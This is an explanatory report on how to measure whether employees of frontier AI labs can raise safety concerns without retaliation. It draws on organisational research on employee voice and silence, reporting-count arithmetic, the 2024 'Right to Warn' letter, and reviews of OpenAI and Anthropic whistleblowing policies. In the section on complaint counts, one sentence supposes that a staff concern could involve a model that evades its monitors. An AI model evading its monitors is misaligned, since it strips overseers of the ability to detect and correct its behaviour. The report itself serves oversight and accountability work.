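# Measuring whether AI lab staff can raise safety concerns without penalty

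## What is being measured, and why few complaints prove little

Employees of companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are often the first to notice that a model behaves dangerously or that a safeguard fails. Whether they tell anyone depends partly on what they expect to happen to them afterwards. To measure whether staff can raise safety concerns without penalty, an assessor has to find out how many staff have concerns, how many of them keep quiet, and what happens to those who speak up. Most of the vocabulary for describing this behaviour comes from organisational psychology, where researchers have studied it in hospitals, schools and offices.

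### Terms

Voice means telling someone at work about a problem, doubt or risk that they could act on. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, restricts "upward voice" to what people tell someone higher in the organisation, and stresses that doing so is voluntary. A remark to a manager in a corridor and a formal filing both count as voice. A reporting channel is any official route for a concern, such as a manager, a hotline, a safety committee or a board member. Whistleblowing is narrower than voice and means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a protected internal channel or to an outside body.

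Silence means holding back a concern. Pinder and Harlos, whose definition appears in *Employee silence, job burnout and job engagement among teachers*, specify that the concern is kept from people who seem able to fix the problem. An engineer who complains to friends at lunch but to nobody with authority is therefore silent. *Reading the Wind*, a paper on how leaders' negative emotions affect employee silence, treats silence and low voice as separate constructs because a person who rarely speaks up may have no ideas or worries to share. The silence rate is the share of people with a concern who did not raise it.

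People keep quiet mainly out of fear of harm or out of futility, the belief that nothing will change. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, calls silence from fear "defensive" or "quiescent" and silence from futility "acquiescent". A penalty, or retaliation, is any loss someone imposes on a person for raising a concern. A chilling effect occurs when colleagues see or hear of a penalty and go quiet themselves.

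Psychological safety is a property of a team. *Breaking the silence* quotes the psychologist Amy Edmondson's definition of it as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Speak-up climate is the shared perception among a team's or company's staff of what happens to people who raise concerns. Members of a research team may feel safe admitting bugs in their own code but all believe that asking the company to delay a launch would end their careers. Because climate is shared, a single survey answer shows only how one person perceives it. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* makes this distinction, treating silence as something that happens across an organisation and the "perceived silence climate" as an individual's interpretation of it.

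### Four questions that people run together

There are four things to measure: whether staff have concerns, whether they raise them, whether anyone with the power to act hears them, and whether raising them harms the speaker. A lab can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. A company may have punished nobody last year because everyone with a concern kept it private. A company may also thank everyone who speaks up, harm none of them and change nothing, which is known as a "deaf effect" in the literature on doctors' silence.

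Managers have heard a concern if they investigate it and explain their decision, even if they reject it. Common definitions of speak-up culture tend to leave out whether concerns are heard. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition under which employees feel comfortable "raising concerns without fear of negative consequences". This covers whether staff can speak and whether they are harmed for it, but a lab could meet it while its leaders ignored every concern, and staff would eventually stop raising them.

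### The arithmetic of a complaint count

The cheapest figure to obtain is the number of concerns in the company's log. In the simplest case, where each person has at most one concern and the company logs every one that reaches it, the number comes from three quantities:

reports = staff × share with a concern × share of those who speak

The last factor equals one minus the silence rate. Suppose two labs each employ 1,000 people and each log 40 reports in a year.

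| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share with a concern | 20% | 5% |
| People with a concern | 200 | 50 |
| Share of those who speak | 20% | 80% |
| Reports | 40 | 40 |
| Silence rate | 80% | 20% |
| People who kept a concern to themselves | 160 | 10 |

The two labs' logs look identical, but Lab A has sixteen times as many unspoken concerns. The count can't distinguish the labs because it fixes only the product (here 4%) of two unknowns, the share of staff who had a concern and the share of those who reported it. If everyone with a concern reports it, 40 reports mean that 4% of staff had one. If 90% of those with a concern stay silent, 40 reports mean that 40% of staff had one, and if 96% stay silent, every employee did. The count therefore shows that at least 40 people had a concern, but it gives no useful upper limit.

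Trends in the number of reports mislead in the same way. If Lab A opens a hotline that people trust and its silence rate falls from 80% to 60%, reports double to 80 with no change in the number of problems. If Lab A then dismisses a well-known critic and the silence rate rises to 90%, reports drop to 20. A board that used the number of reports to measure danger would wrongly conclude that danger had increased after the hotline opened and decreased after the dismissal.

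Real logs add further distortions. One person may file five reports, or five people may report the same fault. Managers may settle a concern in conversation and never record it. If Lab B logs only half of what its 40 speakers raise, its count falls to 20 because of record-keeping alone. A company's own count would also miss a concern that went only to a reporter. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of people raising concerns, and has found insiders who went to journalists without giving their names.

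The formula also doesn't account for how serious a concern is or whether it is correct. Lab A's 160 unspoken worries could all be trivial, while one of Lab B's ten could involve a model that evades its monitors. An assessor therefore needs to ask what people withheld as well as how many withheld something.

### What a penalty can look like

Dismissal is the penalty that outsiders hear about, but employers can penalise staff in other ways. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) summarises a bill of the same name before the US Congress, which would bar employers from discharging, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting, harassing or "in any other manner" discriminating against someone for a protected disclosure. The catch-all phrase matters because many of the losses that count in a research career are small, deniable and hard to find in written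 records.

| Penalty | Record it is likely to leave |
|---|---|
| Dismissal, demotion, suspension | Personnel file, with a date and a stated reason |
| Cancelled equity, or exclusion from a share sale | Equity ledger and sale documents |
| Withdrawal of visa sponsorship | Correspondence and government filings |
| Lower rating, smaller bonus, missed promotion | Appraisal and pay data, with reasons that rest on a manager's judgement |
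| Less computing power, or loss of access to models and data | Allocation and permission logs, if the lab keeps them |
| Removal from a project | Sometimes a staffing record, often only a message |
| Exclusion from meetings | Calendar entries at best |
| Public humiliation, or a name for being difficult | Usually none |
| A quiet word to another employer | Usually none |

Staff seem to expect the penalties in the lower half of that table more than those in the top half. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes one AI employee who, in an anonymous survey, anticipated "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". This is only one respondent, and the survey's full results had not yet been published, but research in other workplaces points the same way. *Weaponizing the Appraisal*, a study of a Saudi multinational,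 lists public shaming and the coercive use of performance reviews among the things that destroy psychological safety. An assessor who counts only dismissals will find few penalties in a company that mostly penalises staff in other ways.

A record shows that a loss occurred, but seldom shows why. Even when someone is dismissed, the motive can be disputed. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company and the researchers give conflicting reasons for the firings.

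### Why speaking up costs more at an AI lab

The classic statement of the problem is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), an open letter of 4 June 2024 from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It argues that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Confidentiality agreements stopped those employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower law helped little because it centres on illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Some signatories also said they feared retaliation.

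The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support a culture of open criticism, with protection for trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

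Six of the eight former employees on the signature list gave their names, compared with one of the five signatories who still worked at a lab. The group is tiny and self-selected, but the pattern fits the idea that people with a job to lose were warier of being identified.

Two years later, more than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs signed another letter, according to Fortune (2026). The formula applies here too. More people may have been concerned, or more of the concerned may have been willing to sign, since it is safer to be one of 1,300 signatories than one of 13. The hundredfold rise in signatures therefore doesn't show that concern rose a hundredfold.

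Several features of the industry make it riskier for staff to speak up. Much of the published argument about these features comes from a small circle of advocates for stronger whistleblower law. Karl Koch, who runs AIWI, and the policy researcher Abra Ganz co-wrote all three policy papers cited in this section. The facts these advocates assemble therefore deserve more weight than their estimates of how much each feature deters people.

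Most accounts begin with the problem that dangerous work can be legal. A bank engineer who sees fraud can point to a statute, but an engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to train often cannot, and so cannot be sure that the law protects a warning. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives some protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, object that it protects a warning about safety only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning that it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A federal bill would protect warnings of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, but Congress had not passed it as of August 2026.

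Employees have an unusually strong financial reason to stay at the company. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Employees come to own this equity in instalments, a process called vesting, and normally forfeit any unvested equity when they leave. On those figures, an engineer with two years of vesting ahead would risk losing about $490,000 to $635,000 through an ordinary dismissal, before any change in the share price. Vested shares carry some risk too. While a company is private, its employees usually depend on company-organised sales to turn shares into cash. Until 2024, OpenAI also made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, The Information reported.

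Confidentiality agreements expose staff to legal risk, or appear to. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping agreements deter people from speaking up even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Complaints about such restrictions have continued since the 2024 letter. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among Google DeepMind staff in London over legally binding limits on what they may say.

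The job market is small. AIWI invites employees of just six labs to its survey of frontier AI staff, and in a field of that size reputations spread. The small market can probably also help someone who is pushed out, since labs compete hard for scarce researchers and another may be eager to hire them. Influence is harder to replace. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes lab staff who confided worries to a team preparing a report for the US State Department. Many of them were weighing how likely they were to lose their say in later decisions if they went public. For someone who joined a lab to make AI safer, that loss may matter more than the money.

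Many lab employees hold H-1B, O-1 or L-1 status, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, so losing their job can also mean having to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues note that the federal bill's ban on retaliation does not mention immigration status.

Finally, few outsiders can judge whether a warning is sound. Wilson and colleagues observe that understanding an AI system's risks often takes deep familiarity with that system, and that government agencies are short of people with the technical knowledge. An employee who speaks up may find nobody independent who can confirm the concern, and the company can call it mistaken with little risk of being contradicted. Sometimes the company is right, which is another reason to measure employees' ability to raise concerns separately from the accuracy of those concerns.

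These pressures also affect outside evaluators, who test models under agreements with a lab and may have no employment relationship with it. The lab can end their access, and Gitau and colleagues conclude that the federal bill as drafted would not protect them against the lab. If "staff" in the formula means only people on the payroll, the calculation omits evaluators who stay silent.

### Who needs the answer

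A company's board needs this measurement because bad news gets lost at each level of management. Campos and colleagues describe how incentives to report good results at each level can leave senior leaders with a small fraction of the relevant information. Lab A's staff had 200 concerns and reported 40. If three layers of managers each pass on half of the concerns they receive, five reach senior leaders. The board that oversees those leaders hears even fewer unless it has its own source.

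Much of what auditors and regulators know about a lab comes from what its employees are willing to tell them. They can use the silence rate to judge how far to trust what they hear. An interviewer who finds no objections to a safety test learns very little unless the staff feel free to object.

Employees mainly need to know what happened to the last person who raised a concern, but they usually have only rumours. The public knows even less, because it cannot inspect the models or question the staff. When a company announces that few employees have raised concerns, outsiders cannot tell whether staff had few concerns or were afraid to raise them.

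## What makes employees stay silent

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management researchers at New York University, shaped much of the modern thinking on this question. In *Organizational silence* (2000), they argued that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees to withhold information about problems on a wide scale. They proposed that employees compare impressions and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, so even those who have never been punished keep quiet. The paper was theoretical and contained no new data.

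For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. Similarly, in an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, cited in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

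The 85% is the share of people who had ever held something back, not the share of concerns that went unraised. It can be high even when people raise most of their concerns. If an employee has ten important concerns over several years and withholds each with a probability of 17%, the chance of withholding at least one is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The sample may also over-represent people with relevant experiences to report, since the researchers recruited volunteers from part-time MBA classes and told them the study was about speaking up to superiors.

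The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Many interviewees gave several, so the shares overlap.

| What the interviewee expected from speaking up | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| A label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% | 12 |
| Damage to a working relationship | 27.5% | 11 |
| No effect | 25% | 10 |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | 9 |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% | 8 |

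Only three more people gave the reason in the top row than mentioned punishment, so the ranking means little. How the researchers divided the answers matters more. Labels, damaged relationships and punishment are all losses that the speaker expects to suffer. If a survey grouped them as "fear", fear would probably be a much more common reason for silence than futility, but if it covered only punishment, punishment and futility would be about equally common.

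Milliken and colleagues also sketched how being labeled a "troublemaker" could lead to a material loss. Coworkers trust the person less and stop inviting them to important discussions. Without information and cooperation, the person's work gets worse, which seems to confirm the label. The researchers called this speculative theory-building, but if it is right, a penalty for speaking up can end up in the records as an accurate report of poor performance.

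Interviewees had often learned from other people's experience to keep quiet. One had heard what the boss told a colleague who raised the same issue, and concluded that asking again would achieve nothing and look bad. Of the 34 who had kept silent, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. These are interviewees' impressions of what their colleagues thought, so they support but don't establish that the climate was shared.

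### Direct managers

*The Bridge*, a research review from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, identifies leadership as one of the best-supported influences on whether employees speak up. It also links hostile supervisors to a weaker climate for speaking up and to employees speaking up less afterwards.

In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) compared managerial openness (showing that input is welcome) with transformational leadership (inspiring staff to pursue change) in a restaurant chain. They surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general manager's behaviour, how safe they felt and how much they spoke up. In a second study, they followed 223 shift managers for ten months. In the survey, both kinds of leadership were associated with employees speaking up more. In the second study, only openness was, after the researchers controlled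 for how much each person had spoken up earlier.

The effects were modest. Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, a summary for practitioners, reports that leadership explained an additional 6% of the variance in voice in the large survey and 2% in the follow-up. For a single predictor, 2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 with the part of voice that other factors left unexplained. The 2% figure probably understates the manager's influence, because controlling for earlier voice also removes any effect the manager had already had. Without that control, leadership explained 8%.

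Psychological safety accounted for part of the link between leadership and speaking up in the large survey, and for all of the link between managers' openness and speaking up in the follow-up. This is consistent with the idea that managers who visibly welcome input make staff feel safe enough to speak. An assessor can therefore learn little from an open-door policy, since employees respond to how the manager behaves when someone walks in.

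A manager who is open to input may matter most to people with little power. Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, and found that feeling powerless plays a key role in employees' silence (NYU Stern, *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*). The effect was much weaker among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input (IEDP, *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*).

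Power in this sense differs from pay or education. James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison collected data from 439 full-time employees (*Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*). They found that people with higher incomes withheld input from senior managers as often as people with lower incomes, and that neither education nor gender made a significant difference (Roberto, 2010, *Myths about Speaking Up*).

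### Leaders further up

A direct manager who listens well may still have no authority to fix the problem. Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, interviewed 89 people at a multinational technology company. The researchers chose two manufacturing units and two research and development units that differed sharply on the "speak up" questions in a company-wide survey. When interviewees explained their beliefs about speaking up, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss.

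People's reasons for staying silent depended on how senior the leader was. Psych Safety's summary of the interviews reports that futility outweighed fear by about 1.8 to 1 when people talked about their direct supervisor, whom they expected to be unable to act. Fear outweighed futility when they talked about more senior leaders, and those who thought speaking up to these leaders was futile expected them to be uninterested. Much of the fear arose because interviewees deferred to authority almost automatically, not because of anything a particular leader had done. A senior leader could therefore be as approachable as a good supervisor and still seem more dangerous to talk to.

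These ratios measure how often people mentioned each reason, and the reasons mentioned most often don't necessarily influence behaviour the most. The ratios still support asking about each level of management separately. A single question about "management" would combine views of a sympathetic team lead who can't delay a product with views of an executive who can.

Detert and Treviño also concluded that the management level that matters most is the one that can resolve a unit's main uncertainties. In manufacturing this was the plant director, and in research and development it was the divisional leader. Some interviewees took hotlines, ombudspersons and scripted meetings with senior leaders as signs that speaking up must be risky, and one asked who paid the ombudsman's salary. The interviews show that people can draw this inference, but not that having a hotline leads employees to raise fewer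 concerns. *Being Bypassed*, an exploratory study of how frontline technology managers view meetings between their staff and their own boss, reports that companies use these meetings widely but that research on them is scarce.

### Learned rules

Some people keep quiet without weighing up their own manager at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate that people take for granted. They drew the beliefs from interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to check whether people elsewhere held them, and then developed questionnaire measures for five of them in two further studies. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a post on the blog From the pages, lists the five, which amount to the following rules:

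- Criticising a plan or process means criticising the boss, who probably identifies with it.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up hurts your career.

The measures helped predict silence even after the researchers accounted for other known influences. Since people can carry such rules from one job to the next, a new manager who has never punished anyone may still have a team that stays silent.

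The rules also complicate any survey that asks staff whether they are afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". An engineer who believes that only finished evidence deserves a director's time may truthfully say they are not afraid and still keep a half-formed worry to themselves for months. Asking what the engineer last decided not to mention is more likely to reveal that worry.

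### How managers treat people who challenge them

Some of the fear is justified. Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) distinguishes speaking up to change accepted policies or practices (challenging voice) from speaking up to defend them (supportive voice). It reports one field study and two experiments, all described in the Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*.

The field study covered 281 restaurant managers and the supervisors who rated them. Managers who challenged existing practice more tended to get lower performance ratings, and those who supported it more tended to get higher ones. This result is ambiguous on its own, since weaker managers might complain more. In the first experiment, 45 MBA students and working professionals played the part of a manager and read materials in which an employee either challenged or supported existing practice. They judged the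 challenger less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less inclined to accept the challenger's ideas. In the second experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates took part in a business simulation, and team leaders again gave lower ratings and less support to members who challenged them.

Burris controlled what participants read in the first experiment, so that experiment supports a causal claim that the field study cannot. But the experiment was small, and the raters had no history with the employee and nothing at stake.

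Other studies have found that people who speak up tend to get better performance ratings. Burris and colleagues (2022) contrast these findings with research holding that managers retaliate against employees who speak up because they feel threatened. The two lines of research may conflict partly because many studies combine helpful suggestions and objections in one score. If a lab rewarded staff for proposing better tests but marked them down for saying that a model should not ship, an average across both groups could show no penalty.

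Insecurity makes managers more defensive. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) found in a field study that managers who doubted their ability to meet the demands of their role asked employees for less input, and that their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, participants who were made to feel less capable as managers also asked for less input, were harsher in judging an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to act on the suggestion. Ego defensiveness explained the pattern. The managers who most need to hear about problems may therefore be the ones who avoid asking.

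An employee's rank also affects whether leaders pay attention to warnings. In a field study of 55 leaders and 214 employees with two rounds of data collection, MacMillan and colleagues (2019) found that leaders were more likely to show interest in messages about threats when the sender held a high rank and was not close to them. Only employees of higher rank, or those whose approach to work centres on preventing harm, were likely to prioritise sending such messages. A junior employee who spots a threat therefore has less reason to expect attention and is less likely to report it.

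### What repeated rejection does

Showing that being ignored causes silence takes an experiment, because interviews can only show that people cite futility as a reason. *Voice in the Void* (Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 654 participants in total, that tested whether resigned silence is a form of learned helplessness, the state in which people stop trying because past efforts had no effect.

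In the first experiment, 339 university students made suggestions on four topics about student life. After each topic, the software told one group that the researchers had kept their suggestions and told another that the researchers had rejected them. A control group received no verdict. All the students could then comment on one more topic. Students whose suggestions had been repeatedly rejected were less likely to comment, and the difference between the groups was modest (Cramér's V = 0.23, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). They also felt more helpless.

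Students in the control group rated their influence at 3.4 out of 5, close to the 3.7 from students told that their suggestions had succeeded and far above the 1.5 from those told that theirs had failed. The control group seems to have assumed that somebody was listening. The session lasted only minutes, so it can't show how long an employee would keep assuming this if a company didn't reply.

The experiment separates futility from fear well because the worst that could happen to the students was a polite rejection. However, only 454 of the 1,233 people who opened the study finished it, and if discouraged participants were more likely to quit, the results understate the effect. The researchers also excluded 99 people who made no suggestion on the first topic, because someone who never speaks can't learn that speaking fails. That was sensible, but it means the findings apply only to people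 who were willing to speak at the start.

### Voice and silence are not opposites

Employees who speak up more stay silent only slightly less. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) examined this relationship in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, using a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and a six-month panel study, which questioned the same people repeatedly. The pooled correlation between voice (speaking up) and silence was −0.15.

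If both scores are normally distributed, a correlation of −0.15 means that about 45% of the employees in the more outspoken half of a company are also in the more silent half. The figure would be 50% if voice and silence were unrelated, and zero if they were exact opposites.

On any single issue, a person either raises a concern or withholds it. The two come apart over many issues because people, like the two labs that logged 40 reports each, differ in how many concerns they have. Consider three engineers over one year:

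| | Concerns | Raised | Withheld | Silence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Engineer B | 20 | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| Engineer C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

Like the labs, A and B speak up equally often but withhold different numbers of concerns. A and C withhold the same number, though A speaks up often and C never does.

Voice and silence also have different main predictors. Perceived impact is the belief that speaking up can change something. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* gives the results of the meta-analysis, which covered 162 papers:

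| | Share of explained variance due to perceived impact | Share due to psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

These figures are shares of the variance that the predictors explained, which may be a small part of the total. If the predictors together explained 20% of the differences in voice between people, perceived impact would account for about 13 percentage points and psychological safety for about 6. There is also less evidence on silence, from roughly 12,500 respondents compared with more than 50,000 for voice.

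Sherf and colleagues explain the pattern with two motivational systems. One moves people towards rewards and leads them to speak up in pursuit of a better outcome, and the other moves them away from harm and leads them to stay silent to protect themselves. Andrieu and colleagues object that this leaves out resigned employees, who feel no threat but withhold concerns because nobody acts on them. They suggest that repeated failure switches off the reward-seeking system. A survey that measures silence mainly with statements about self-protection will miss these employees, and its silence score will track psychological safety almost by definition.

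An assessor therefore needs separate measures of voice, silence, perceived impact and safety. A psychological safety score alone, even one from Edmondson's widely used team survey, could be high at a company where staff feel safe but have stopped raising concerns because they expect no response. Protection from punishment should help people who are afraid, but those who expect no response need to see leaders act on a concern or explain why they rejected it.

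Silence is also more closely linked to burnout than voice is. In the meta-analysis by Sherf and colleagues, it accounted for 92% of the variance in burnout that voice and silence together explained. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi and colleagues, 2025) later pooled 84 studies with 34,975 participants and found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and a combined measure of more silence and less voice, or about 13% of the variance. The correlation doesn't show which comes first, since exhausted people may also lack the energy to start an argument. An unusually high burnout score is at most a reason to look for silence in a team.

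### How strong the causal evidence is

Much of this literature relies on one-time surveys of employees about their manager and their own behaviour. The results can be misleading even when everyone answers honestly.

One problem is that both answers come from the same person. Someone who is happy at work may describe the manager as open and also claim to speak up often. Suppose this mood accounts for a quarter of the variance in each answer. The two answers will then correlate at 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) even if the manager has no effect on whether employees speak up. That correlation corresponds to about 6% of the variance, as much as leadership added in Detert and Burris's large survey. They controlled for job satisfaction, which should remove some of this bias but probably not all of it.

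Asking both employees and supervisors can change the result. Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, a dissertation covering 1,032 staff at an investment firm, tested how well the learned rules predict how much employees speak up. Which rules mattered depended on whether the employee or the supervisor was the one asked. Employees may remember hints that the manager never noticed, and managers don't see what employees tell other people. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, a study of 7,578 subordinates and 335 managers, examines disagreement between the two groups' reports and relates it to performance ratings and dismissals.

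Speaking up may also increase psychological safety, because people who do it and suffer no harm may conclude that it is safe. The best evidence against this is the panel study by Sherf and colleagues, in which earlier voice and silence did not predict later perceptions of impact or safety. But a panel study can't rule out a third factor that changes at the same time. For example, a new manager might make a team feel safer and also hold more meetings where people can speak up.

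There are many possible third factors. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, by Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2017), found that voice is associated with a wide range of personality traits, job attitudes, emotions, beliefs, leader behaviours and workplace features. "Promotive" voice means suggesting improvements, and "prohibitive" voice means warning of a problem or risk. Most safety concerns are prohibitive, which appears to be harder on the speaker. Voicing a warning raises the speaker's anxiety, while suggesting an improvement raises pride, according to Psych Safety's summary of Morrison's 2023 review.

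The experiments avoid most of these problems, but their stakes are low. They show that rejection can discourage people from speaking, that challenging the status quo can lower a person's rating, and that insecurity can make a manager less receptive. Researchers can't ethically punish randomly chosen employees to see whether their colleagues go quiet, so the claim that serious retaliation silences bystanders rests on interviews and surveys. The claim is very plausible, but no experiment shows how large the effect is.

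### What carries over to AI labs

None of these studies took place at a frontier AI lab. The research and development units in Detert and Treviño's interviews come closest, and much of the best quantitative evidence comes from restaurants. The findings that depend least on the type of workplace are the safest to apply to AI labs. Across 162 papers, how much people say is a poor guide to how much they withhold, and there is no obvious reason AI researchers would be an exception. What Detert, Burris and Harrison found is also a reason not to assume that well-paid, highly educated staff will speak their minds.

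Effect sizes transfer less well to AI labs. Detert and Burris suggested that their estimates may be near the lower bound, because restaurant workers can easily take their skills to "the store down the street". They expected a manager's openness to matter more where employees find it hard to leave. Unvested equity and visa sponsorship make it hard to leave an AI lab, while competition for researchers makes it easier. We can therefore only guess whether managers have more influence on whether employees speak up at a lab than in a restaurant.

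Whether fear or futility silences more staff at AI labs is also conjecture. Detert and Treviño's results suggest that a researcher might see a team lead as powerless and an executive as dangerous. The rule about needing solid data could strongly deter staff from raising concerns about future models, because that data may not exist yet. Both ideas are worth testing in a survey.

Staff who argue openly about technical work may still stay silent about other concerns. In the 2003 interviews, about a quarter of the interviewees could speak up only to certain people or about certain issues, and most of them were comfortable discussing specific tasks and projects but not wider problems in the organisation. An assessor who watches researchers criticise each other's experiments therefore learns little about whether the same people would ask an executive to delay a launch.

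## Checking policies, contracts and reporting channels

Reading a lab's whistleblowing policy and standard contracts is the easiest check an assessor can make. One person can do it in a few days without interviewing anyone. The review shows what the company has promised, who isn't covered, and whether one document removes protections that another grants. It doesn't show whether managers keep the promises, and staff respond more to how managers behave than to what a policy says.

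An assessor learns more from finding a poor policy, or none, than from finding a sound one. Suppose half of all labs are fair to people who raise concerns, and that 90% of these labs have a sound policy, as do 60% of the unfair labs. Finding a sound policy raises the chance that a lab is fair only from 50% to 60%, while finding a poor policy, or none, lowers it to 20%. If a law forces every lab to adopt a sound policy, having one is no evidence of fairness.

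### Reading the policy

It helps to check how a policy would apply to one imagined employee, such as an engineer who believes that a planned launch is dangerous, although it breaks no law and an executive has already approved it. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), issued on 12 January, is a good one to practise on because it is unusually detailed for an AI lab.

The first thing to check is whom a policy covers. OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Former employees and job applicants appear only in an appendix for the European Union, so an engineer who resigns in California before speaking up has a weaker claim to protection. Contractors must usually raise concerns with their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

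The next step is to check which concerns the policy covers. OpenAI accepts "AI safety concerns" even when nobody has broken a rule, so the engineer can use the policy. However, these concerns follow a different route from reports of misconduct.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as an aim | No stated time |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance staff and subject experts |
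| What they decide | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Update | Normally within 30 days | When the review ends |
| Later check on the reporter | Possible after 30–45 days in some cases | None stated |

OpenAI says the safety route is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance staff may send the concern up to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the appropriate people have already made the decision. The engineer could get that second answer without anyone re-examining the danger. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new deadlines a major improvement, but OpenAI commits to them only for misconduct. Safety concerns and misconduct are also hard to tell apart. OpenAI lists breaches of its own safety framework as safety concerns but treats intentional violations of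 its AI safety policies as misconduct, and an engineer often can't know what a colleague intended.

A policy may protect only reports that the company has breached its own safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that the document Anthropic released covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. If the framework permits the launch, our engineer has no breach to report. A company that loosens its framework also reduces the range of concerns that such a policy protects.

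A policy's standard of belief should protect people who make honest mistakes. OpenAI requires a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, and it excludes only reports that the person knows are false or misleading. Its earlier policy (OpenAI, 2024) was more explicit, promising protection "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated". That wording could reassure staff who think they need solid data before they speak up.

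The assessor should then trace who receives the report and whom those people answer to. At OpenAI, the person investigating a misconduct case discusses the findings with partners such as HR and then goes to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". AIWI found that reports at Anthropic go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. The person who oversees compliance with the framework therefore also receives most complaints of noncompliance. Neither arrangement proves that an investigation would be biased. But the engineer's concern is about an executive, and according to AIWI, OpenAI sets out no separate route for complaints about senior leaders.

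Anonymity has to last beyond the first message, because investigators usually need to ask questions. OpenAI's Compliance team manages the Integrity Line, a reporting service that lets staff exchange messages with an anonymous sender. OpenAI states that it can't obtain metadata that would reveal who the sender is, but the content of a report may still identify them. If only five people saw the test result in the report, the sender can be narrowed down to those five whatever software is used.

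Appeals and outside reporting matter most when the company rejects a concern. OpenAI offers no appeal, but it allows staff to go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. Outside the EU, it doesn't promise the same for going to the press, so it doesn't meet the fourth principle of the 2024 Right to Warn letter, which asked companies to protect public disclosure after other routes had failed.

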